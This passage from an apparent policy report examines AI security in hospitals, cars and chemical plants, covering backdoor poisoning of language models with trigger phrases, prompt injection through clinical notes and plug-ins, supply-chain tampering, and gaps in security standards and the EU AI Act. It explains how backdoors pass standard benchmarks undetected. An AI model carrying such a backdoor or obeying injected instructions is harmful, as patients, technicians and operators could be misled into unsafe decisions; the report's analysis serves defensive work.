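| 500 | Success at every model size |

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

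The team found the same pattern in later training, when developers adapt a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This stage probably matters more to a hospital, which is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch.

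Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive later safety training. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, while a subtler one, such as recommending the wrong dose to certain patients, might need more poisoned examples.

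Data poisoning threatens image models as well as language models. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies. For the type of neural network common in radiology, it reports attack success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images. Most of that evidence comes from laboratory tests on general photographs, with only some medical images, so the figures may not apply in hospitals.

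### Supply chain: changing what the developer installs

Developers rarely build a whole AI system themselves. They often start from a model that someone else trained and run it with software libraries that others maintain. A supply-chain attack tampers with one of these parts before the developer receives it.

A tampered library is malicious software and can do whatever the system allows that library to do. A tampered model file is harder to find because inspecting the model's weights does not reveal a planted fault. The fault is present before the developer collects data or tests the system, even if the developer does both well.

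A supply-chain attack can also cause more widespread harm than an attack on one site. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone poisons a medical model at its vendor, affecting 50 to 200 institutions at once. The institutions could not easily discover the fault by comparing results, because they would all have the same one.

### Prompt injection: changing what a language model reads

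A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. An attacker can therefore target the model by placing instructions in text it will read, without access to the model or its training data.

In a hospital, injected text could arrive in a web page or a clinical note. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that it can also come through plug-ins and other third-party components without the user's knowledge. A clinician or patient who trusts the altered advice could make a medication error. In a plant, injected text in a supplier's document could cause a maintenance assistant to tell a technician that a valve needs no inspection. A car's voice assistant is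 less dangerous as long as it cannot control the steering or brakes.

*Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, a trade-press report, describes a controlled simulation in which prompt injection led commercial models, both small and flagship, to give unsafe or contraindicated recommendations. The clinical paper *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own. This seems right, because poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, while an injected instruction can work as soon as a model reads it.

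### Conventional intrusion: attacking the host

A model runs on a computer, which usually sits on a network with other devices, some of them old. An attacker who controls that computer or its connections doesn't have to fool the model. An intruder at the chemical plant could replace the live gas readings with yesterday's. The shutdown model would correctly find no leak in the data it receives, and the plant would keep running while gas escapes. The intruder could also block the shutdown command on its way to the valves. In a car, false commands on the internal network could apply the brakes regardless of what the camera detects.

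Old devices make attacks easier because their makers may no longer fix known weaknesses. A hospital might run a new diagnostic model on images from a 15-year-old scanner that accepts commands from any computer on the network. Vassilev and colleagues note that the impact of attacks on machine learning models may also depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure.

Ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, can stop a model from working. That is less dangerous if staff can do the task themselves, but they may be out of practice if the model has done it for years.

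### Whether thin data make poisoning easier

Data poisoning seems closely connected to gaps in data coverage. If a dataset has few clean examples of a condition, an attacker has fewer to outweigh, and testers have fewer chances to notice the effect of the poisoning.

A simple calculation supports the first half of this argument. Suppose the data contain $m$ honest examples of a condition, and an attacker adds $k$ examples of the same condition with a wrong label. For a model flexible enough to treat the condition separately, the usual training penalty is smallest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of

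$$q = \frac{k}{m + k}$$

If the attacker adds 250 images to a condition with 100,000 clean ones, the poisoned share $q$ is about 0.25%. If the condition has only 50 clean images, $q$ is about 83%. Images from other conditions do not affect $q$, so a million images of daytime junctions would not protect the model on foggy nights.

The formula also helps explain why more clean text did not protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained. A backdoor trigger is in effect a condition that clean data do not cover. The clean text in their training data presumably never contained the trigger phrase, so $m$ was zero for every model, however much clean text there was.

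However, the formula is too simple. When $m$ is zero, it predicts that even one poisoned document will succeed, but 100 were not enough. A model needs a certain number of repetitions to learn a behaviour. It also generalises from one condition to similar ones, which should help defenders. Clean images of pedestrians on clear nights probably improve a detector's results on foggy nights, and might partly cancel the effect of the attacker's examples.

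The experiment also did not directly test the claim that thin data coverage makes poisoning easier. It varied the total amount of clean text, not the number of clean examples that contained the trigger. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples constant, vary the number of clean examples of the same condition, and measure when the attack stops working. Without such a test, the claim rests mainly on theory.

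Abtahi and colleagues' claim that small, specialised medical datasets are more vulnerable fits poorly with their own conclusion that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. If 250 images are enough in any dataset, a dataset of 10,000 is no easier to poison than one of a million. The poisoned images should also be easier to find in the smaller dataset. A reviewer who checks 200 random images would expect to see five poisoned ones there, but would probably see none in the larger dataset. The number of clean examples of each condition seems more relevant than the size of the dataset, and even a large dataset can have very few for some conditions.

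### How good test results can hide a planted fault

The second half of the argument, that testers have fewer chances to notice, has better support. Suppose a detector is 99% accurate on a test set of 10,000 images, and ten of those images show the condition that the attacker chose. If the attack makes the detector get all ten wrong, its accuracy falls to about 98.9%. Chance alone makes accuracy vary by about 0.1 percentage points between test sets of this size, so a drop this small would give testers no reason to investigate.

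With an artificial trigger, the average may not change at all, because no ordinary test image contains the trigger. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the Llama models with backdoors did about as well on standard benchmarks as those trained without poisoned data. They also mostly behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger, so testing such phrases would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

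Poisoned data can make a coverage report look better. The small pedestrian dataset described earlier had no images of mid-block crossings at night. Suppose an outside contributor supplies 300 such images and labels the pedestrians in them as empty road. Pair coverage rises from 12 of 16 to 13 of 16, because the measure does not use labels. If the developers then divide all their images at random into training and test sets, the test labels contain the same error, and a model that misses these pedestrians is scored as correct.

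Testers are more likely to find such a fault if they report accuracy separately for each condition and collect and label the test images independently. This works only for faults tied to a condition they test, and an attacker who uses an artificial trigger will probably choose one they do not test.

A planted fault may also look like an ordinary gap in the data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical pneumonia detector that an attacker has poisoned to miss the disease in one group of patients. Because medical models often do worse for some groups, the hospital might blame a shortage of data. Collecting more unpoisoned examples might weaken the planted fault, but the attacker would still have access to the data.

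### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions". They mention stop signs that a model misclassified as speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. These cases appear to be research demonstrations rather than incidents in which an attacker harmed road users.

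The other evidence also comes from experiments and hypothetical scenarios, not recorded attacks. Wang and colleagues tested real cars using altered signs they had put up themselves. Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on a dataset, and Souly and colleagues trained their own models. Abtahi and colleagues describe all eight attack scenarios in their review as projections, "not documented incidents".

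None of these works documents a case in which somebody harmed people by fooling or poisoning a model in a car, hospital or plant. There also seems to be no systematic public count of such attacks, so the true number is unknown.

The absence of documented cases could mean that such attacks are rare. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and a criminal who wants money from a hospital can use ransomware without knowing anything about its models. But some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. Their estimate is based on expert judgement because there are no confirmed cases to measure.

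Conventional intrusions are even harder to count. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital's network also disables any AI that depends on it, but the incident would probably be recorded as a ransomware attack, with no mention of the AI.

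## What makes a security standard outdated for AI

Hospitals, carmakers and plant operators usually defend their systems by following a security standard. Critics often call these standards outdated for AI, but "outdated" can mean three different things:

- The standard deals with flaws in code, which a supplier can patch, but the weakness lies in what a model has learned.
- The standard is sound, but practice lags behind it. Staff share passwords, install unsigned files or run systems that the maker no longer supports.
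- Attackers move faster than the update cycle that the standard allows.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Rewording a standard could help with weaknesses in learned models, but it won't help a plant that ignores the current edition, and even a plant that follows every rule may patch too slowly.

### Four standards

| Standard | Editions | Subject | Treatment of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2005, 2013, 2022 | How an organisation manages information security | The organisation tracks technical vulnerabilities and takes appropriate measures |
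| IEC 62443, parts 3-3 and 4-1 | 2013 and 2018 | Industrial control systems and the way suppliers develop their products | The supplier sets its own policy on how fast it delivers security updates |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Road vehicles, from design to decommissioning | The maker monitors, analyses and manages vulnerabilities |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | 2021 | Health software, including software in medical devices | Largely follows IEC 62443-4-1 |

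None of these editions has requirements specific to learned models. Their age doesn't fully explain the omission, because researchers had described evasion attacks on neural networks by 2013.

The omission matters less where a standard is general. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its own risks and choose controls for them, so a plant operator could list data poisoning as a risk, though nothing in the text prompts this. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as any characteristic, defect or not, that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A pedestrian detector that a sticker can fool has such a weakness, so a carmaker can include it in the threat analysis the standard requires.

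Specific controls are a bigger problem. IEC 62443-3-3 requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect the process. For a gas sensor, this might mean rejecting a concentration of 300% or a letter where a number should be. In an evasion attack on a camera, every altered pixel still has a permitted value, so the image passes validation but still causes the model to make an error.

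### Why vulnerability catalogues fit models poorly

Security teams learn about flaws from catalogues. The main one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number and links it to particular products and versions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10.

Both work well for the software around a model. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), an audit of AI governance frameworks, gives the example of CVE-2023-6975, a flaw in the machine-learning tool MLflow that let attackers write files where they should not. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and an engineer can look up the affected versions and install a corrected one.

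A model's sensitivity to stickers is harder to record. It may not be specific to one product, since Wang and colleagues designed their stickers on publicly available models and then used them to fool a commercial car. There may also be no corrected version to install, because even if retraining protects a model against one sticker, an attacker can search for another.

Severity is also hard to express as a single score, because the same kind of attack can work on one car and fail on another, and because the consequences depend on what the model is used for. The same image model could sort holiday photographs or stop a robot when someone walks in. CVSS lets users adjust a score to their own circumstances, but the published score usually doesn't account for them.

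The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue includes only those with a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as an update. An evasion weakness would probably have neither, even if criminals were using it. This may be one reason nobody has a good public count of attacks on models.

### ENISA's gap analysis

The most detailed study of how far existing standards cover AI is *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It argues that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software can apply to AI if someone provides guidance. It concludes that ISO/IEC 27001, its companion ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality standard ISO 9001 can partly reduce the risks.

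The main example is data poisoning, a form of data manipulation. Quality standards already contain measures against data manipulation, but these measures do not mention poisoning, so a short guide could explain the connection.

They also describe several limits to this approach:

- An organisation complies with ISO/IEC 27001 as an organisation. The right measures for a particular system depend on a separate analysis of that system.
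- Models are opaque, which can hinder ordinary software quality checks.
- Existing standards lack metrics and test procedures suited to a model's huge range of inputs and its sensitivity to small changes.
- Research on evasion and poisoning is still too immature in places for anyone to write a full standard.
- No standard adequately sets out the skills that people who audit, test or certify AI systems need.

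A company that trains gas-leak models might hold a genuine ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering its offices, email and customer records. A plant operator could not infer from that certificate that anyone had checked the training data.

Bezombes and colleagues are less clear about traceability, meaning a record of where data and model components came from. In their analysis, they call it largely unaddressed, but in their conclusion they say that various standards and drafts cover it well and that the problem lies in practice. If the conclusion is right, developers need to start using those standards and drafts, and another standard would add little.

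ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that ENISA listed as a draft, was published in December 2023. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, both still proposals in 2023, are now law. The July 2026 amendment lets some AI systems meet the AI Act's security requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which moves EU law closer to the view that AI is software. ENISA's argument supports that approach only if developers also get the AI-specific guidance ENISA called for.

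### An audit that scored the gaps

The authors of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* tried to measure how much security an organisation gets by following AI guidance. They audited three documents:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO
- ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group

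None of these is a security standard, as the audit acknowledges, but some organisations use them as if they were.

Five researchers read each document line by line and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, mostly those rated most serious, and kept a finding only if at least three of them supported it. The final list contains 136 concerns, such as undefined terms and processes that lack instructions.

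The researchers gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two. From these ratings they derived several scores, including a "compliance-security gap" that they describe as the share of high-risk concerns left unaddressed. By its definition, however, the score seems to be just the share of all concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. It can be recalculated from the counts in the paper's text:

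| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Resulting share | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ICO | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

None of the published figures matches the recalculated shares, which barely differ between the three frameworks. The paper also gives 56.41% for NIST in its discussion, and one of its tables swaps the NIST and ALTAI counts.

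The average "root cause vulnerability score" contains no information about security because it depends only on the number of causes. Each cause's score is its share of the total risk, and the shares add up to 1, so the average is always 0.25 for four causes and 0.33 for three. The published averages are therefore 0.25 for NIST and the ICO, which have four causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three.

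ALTAI scores worst on the "attack vector potential index", at 0.51, against 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. Squaring each cause's share of a standard's concerns and adding the results reproduces all three numbers, so the index seems to measure how concentrated the concerns are in a few categories. ALTAI scores high because 19 of its 28 concerns fall under "under-defined process", and that concentration is weak evidence of how easily anyone could attack a system.

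Even with correct arithmetic, expert ratings would limit what the scores can show. A likely event with moderate damage gets 4 × 2 = 8, the same as an unlikely catastrophe at 2 × 4. The researchers agreed closely on which concerns were present, but the reported agreement does not cover the severity ratings. They also acknowledge that they may have missed concerns and that they assumed flawless implementation. The individual findings are more useful than the scores because readers can check them, for example by looking at whether NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined.

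### When practice lags behind the standard

Many weaknesses that people blame on old standards already violate them. IEC 62443-4-1 requires suppliers to provide a way to verify the integrity of scripts, executables and other important files, which should include model files. IEC 62443-3-3 has four security levels, and from the second upwards it requires a control system to identify each user individually. A control room with one shared password doesn't meet that requirement, and revising the standard would not fix the violation.

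Patching shows the same lag. According to Paubox, a healthcare email security company, the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that organisations had fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year. Tenable, another security vendor, attributes the figure to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Patching may not have worsened as much as this drop suggests, because the share also falls when organisations have more flaws to fix.

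Hospital security often lags because of the equipment itself. Old medical devices may run on operating systems that no longer receive patches, according to LA Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity*. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that many cannot meet the current requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without significant redesign. New software fixed most of the Fresenius Kabi infusion systems covered by one alert on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, but about 1,200 pumps needed hardware changes. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in the cases it lists, and of no deliberate attack on specific devices in clinical use.

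Old devices matter for AI even if they contain no model, because a diagnostic model may depend on their images.

### Attackers who move faster than updates

AI also gives attackers new tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth in a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

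AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

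The trend is uncertain because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and many of the task times are experts' estimates rather than timed attempts. The models also had limited computing power, so the results understate what they can do with more. The network simulations probably make attacks look easier than they are, because the networks were small and undefended and the models started with access. A real plant may have staff watching for intruders, although one with a shared password and unsupported computers may not be much harder to attack than the simulation.

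Faster attacks can also make old risk assessments wrong. ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers rate an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires, and the security levels in IEC 62443 depend on an attacker's skills and resources. Suppose engineers in 2022 rated an attack as impractical because it would take an expert six months. If an amateur with an AI tool can now do it in a week, the rating is wrong even though the car or plant hasn't changed.

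The clearest official response covers US federal agencies rather than cars or medical devices. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) directed agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer others. Its stated reason is that AI may help attackers find and exploit flaws. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Automox, which sells patching software, compares this with earlier limits of about two weeks. The deadline depends on whether a flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them control of the system.

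The trade association AFCEA reports that CISA has "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt the directive, but private companies, such as those that run chemical plants, aren't legally required to.

Medical devices seem to have no comparable deadline. US law requires manufacturers to plan to address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", as quoted by the vendor Censinet. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), they must provide patches regularly or as soon as possible, depending on the type of flaw. The FDA's 2016 guidance offers manufacturers relief from a reporting duty if, among other conditions, they fix a flaw within 60 days of learning about it, but this is an incentive, not a deadline. The agency's 2026 guidance for new devices is non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

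There are good reasons not to copy the three-day rule. A bad patch is more dangerous in an infusion pump, where a failure can kill someone, than in an office computer. Waymo, for example, attributed many of the school bus violations in Atlanta and Austin to its own software update. An evasion weakness may also have no patch, and developers who retrain a model have to test it again. A more realistic emergency rule might require the operator to restrict the system or switch to a fallback within three days and give the supplier longer to find a permanent fix.

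### The argument from compliance

People who infer that a system is secure because it meets a standard rely on four premises:

1. The standard addresses the attacks that the system faces.
2. The organisation carries out the standard's controls.
3. Those controls work on learned models.
4. They keep working until the next revision.

Anyone who accepts all four has good reason to call the system secure enough for its stated use. The second is the easiest to check, because an auditor can look for shared passwords and unsigned files. Whether the controls work on learned models depends on the attack:

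| Attack | Typical control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional intrusion | Separate networks, individual accounts, updates | Much the same as for other software |
| Tampered model file | Integrity check | A fault that somebody planted before the supplier signed the file |
| Data poisoning | Restricted access to data | A contributor with legitimate access |
| Evasion | Input validation | An altered image in a valid format |
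| Prompt injection | Input validation | An instruction written as ordinary text |

The argument from compliance is therefore fairly strong for conventional intrusion and weak for evasion. Its strength also depends on how a standard defines its subject. If an auditor counts the contractor who alters sensor recordings as a data manipulation threat, ISO/IEC 27001 covers him in principle, but the plant still needs a control that works, such as comparing his recordings with an independent set.

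A fast-moving attacker undermines the fourth premise, and so does a model that keeps learning during use. Such a model might change the day after it receives a three-year certificate. Bezombes and colleagues note that it is also easy to poison, because incoming data is very hard to check in real time. A high-risk system of this kind would need continuous validation and perhaps continuous certification, which they consider feasible in principle but still a subject for research.

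### Adapting old standards or writing new ones

One argument for adapting old standards is that they already handle ransomware and other conventional intrusions. Another is that companies have staff, auditors and contracts built around them. Separate AI standards could duplicate this work, and Bezombes and colleagues warn that security and AI committees might write conflicting requirements for the same property, such as robustness.

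Supporters of new standards can answer that auditors check what the text requires. If a control mentions only "data manipulation", an auditor without machine-learning training may look at database permissions and never ask who labelled the images. Learned models also create attack surfaces that ordinary software lacks. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that the FDA guidance and a newer industry text both recognise this.

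The industry text, CR515, comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. AAMI (2026) says its committee chose a short consensus report over a full standard because threats were developing quickly. It released the report in 2025, and by March 2026 the FDA had added it to its database of recognised standards. The report covers threats from data collection to maintenance. A short report can be published quickly, but it offers guidance on a narrow topic and cannot supply test methods that researchers have not yet worked out.

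The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because ENISA's position already includes AI-specific guidance. The main question is whether a reliable control exists. One exists for unsigned model files, so adding a sentence to an existing standard would be enough. For evasion, a new standard could require developers to test against known attacks and report the results, but passing those tests would not guarantee that a model is secure against attacks published later.

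It would be sensible to keep slow-changing rules, such as those on access and networks, in the established standards and put attack lists and tests in short documents that experts revise every year or so. The FDA already revises its guidance more often than it used to. The consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists editions from 2014, 2016, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Frequent revision creates problems, however, because a device can take years to develop and then stay in a hospital for a decade or more. Regulators would have to decide each time whether a new test applies only to new products or also to those already in use.

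## What current law and standards require of data and security

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to develop a high-risk AI system, and Article 15 covers the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither sets a numerical threshold. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, decides what is good enough and must be able to justify that decision.

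### Article 10: data

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Three of its paragraphs bear on data coverage:

- Paragraph 2 lists practices for managing data. Providers must deal with the origin and labelling of the data, state what the data are supposed to represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.
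- Paragraph 3 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.
- Paragraph 4 requires the data to take into account what is particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

These duties apply to the specific datasets used for each system. A general company policy on data governance does not fulfil them, as the data-security vendor Sentra (2026) points out.

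Suppose 2% of the images used to train a chest X-ray model show children, and the provider sells the model to hospitals where 10% of patients are children. The Act does not specify whether 2% is "sufficiently" representative. The provider could argue that the model does equally well on children, and an authority could reply that the test set contained too few children to tell.

"Complete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every relevant combination of conditions appears in the data, or that the records have no missing entries. An X-ray dataset with every field filled in can still have no images of children taken on a portable scanner.

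The July 2026 amendment left these requirements in place but changed the rules on sensitive data. Providers could already use data on health or ethnicity, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The European Union moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital may now use such data to check whether its X-ray model misses more disease in one ethnic group, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Article 4a does not require this check, but a hospital that runs it must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

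### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article does not define that level, but the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring it.

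Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. But they choose the test set, and the same model can score 94% or 86% depending on the mix of cases, as the cats-and-dogs example showed. Article 15 does not expressly require separate figures for each condition or patient group.

The cybersecurity paragraph is more specific than the older security standards. It requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Prompt injection is not named, though it probably counts as an input designed to make a model make a mistake.

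The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether this covers the contractor who falsifies sensor recordings for the gas-shutdown system, because the plant authorised him to supply them. It probably does, since nobody authorised him to falsify them and the article lists data poisoning without any exception for insiders.

### What Article 42 presumes

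Article 42 resembles the two inferences on which much assurance rests, from covered conditions to safety and from a met standard to security. However, its presumptions are much narrower. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, has three paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Condition | Requirement treated as met | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42(1) | The provider trained and tested the system on data reflecting its setting of use | Article 10(4) | The rest of Article 10 and all of Article 15 |
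| 42(2) | The system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme | The cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it | Attacks outside the certificate, accuracy, robustness and Article 10 |
| 42(3) | The system meets conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act | The cybersecurity part of Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and Article 10 |

The first presumption covers only the setting. If the X-ray provider trains and tests on images from German hospitals and sells only to German hospitals, the law presumes that the data take the German setting into account. The images may still have wrong labels or include too few children, problems that Article 10(3) covers. The presumption would apply even if the system had done badly in the tests, because Article 42(1) requires testing on suitable data but sets no standard for the results.

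An authority can also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that every image came from a large university hospital when most buyers are small clinics with older scanners.

The presumption of compliance in Article 42(1) may save providers little work. To claim it, a provider needs data "reflecting" the setting, which is almost the same as the underlying requirement for data that "take into account" the setting. A provider who can prove the first has more or less proved the second. The AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission runs, summarises the condition more loosely as data "relevant to their intended use". That summary is not binding, and a provider who relied on it could claim the presumption with data that are relevant but do not come from the place where the system will be used.

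The second presumption depends on what a certificate covers. The schemes come from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and certification under them is voluntary. The first scheme the EU adopted, known as EUCC, is for digital products in general, such as chips and smart cards. Under such a scheme, evaluators check a product against its maker's security claims. If a certificate covers only how a camera's chip stores its encryption keys, for example, it supports no presumption that the model running on the chip is secure against stickers that could fool it.

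Holistic AI's *Recital 122*, which reproduces the legislature's explanation of Article 42, adds that certification does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. So if a certified model fails when a hospital buys a new scanner, the provider cannot use the certificate to show that the model meets those requirements.

### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The third paragraph is new in the AI Act, but its rule has been in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act since 2024. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment repeats the rule to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

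Better Regulation, a legal database, reproduces the three conditions in that article:

1. The product fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes fulfil the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

Under the third condition, complying with one law does not automatically count as complying with the other. A manufacturer who has secured a gas detector's passwords, updates and network connections, but has never considered data poisoning, has not demonstrated the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15. A recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), supports this reading by requiring the risk assessment for such products to consider risks to the AI system's own resilience.

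The declaration's reliability therefore depends largely on how carefully it is checked. The manufacturer writes it, and where the law allows self-assessment, no outside examiner has to read it before the product goes on sale. A manufacturer who misunderstands evasion could in good faith sign a declaration that an expert would reject.

The rule also applies to a limited range of systems. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, most road vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own security rules. It covers machinery, but Article 42 has not applied directly to machinery since July 2026. Article 42(3) therefore matters mostly for other equipment, such as gas appliances or devices for explosive atmospheres, and for some of the uses listed in Annex III.

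### Which sectors the articles reach

Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. Products in Section A, including medical devices, lifts and gas appliances, have to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly. For products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the EU has to take the requirements of Articles 10 and 15 into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

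The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add matching requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

For Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the Act's corresponding duties can be limited. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 10 and 15, so a maker of medical devices can't yet be certain which parts of these articles will apply in full.

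### The postponed dates

Articles 10 and 15 were to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. The amendment postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment did not postpone the section of the Act that contains Article 42, but the article's presumptions have little practical effect until Articles 10 and 15 apply.

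The European Union gave two reasons for the postponement: standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Without standards, providers would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means and might have paid for the wrong tests.

Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the recitals, a system qualifies if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on sale before then. A manufacturer who sells the first unit of an X-ray system in July 2028 can therefore still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting Article 10. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

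The exemption protects manufacturers from having to redesign approved products. But it could discourage improvements, because a manufacturer that fills a serious gap in the training data might change the design enough to lose the exemption. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will probably depend on how much the model's behaviour changes.

### The European standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, are writing the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the main ones. By July 2026, the committee had published 18 documents and was still working on 35.

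The Commission has so far cited one harmonised standard for high-risk AI in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management, in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

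EN 18286 specifies how a provider should organise its work. A provider who follows it is presumed to have a quality management system that complies with the Act, but the presumption does not extend to whether its dataset is representative or its model resists evasion. The standard's scope also limits self-assessment that depends on following harmonised standards, because quality management is only one of the Act's requirements. Common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself, could fill the gap.

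#### prEN 18282 on cybersecurity

The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for public enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards. It supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. Providers first describe how and where the system will operate and which parts need protection. They then identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks, choose measures, test them and document the results.

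The measures are organised by the five kinds of weakness named in Article 15. For each, the draft covers prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. For data poisoning at the gas plant, these might correspond to:

- prevention: restricting who can supply recordings
- detection: comparing the recordings with an independent set
- response: taking the affected model out of service
- resolution: retraining it without the altered recordings
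- control: making sure that a second, conventional detector can also shut the plant down

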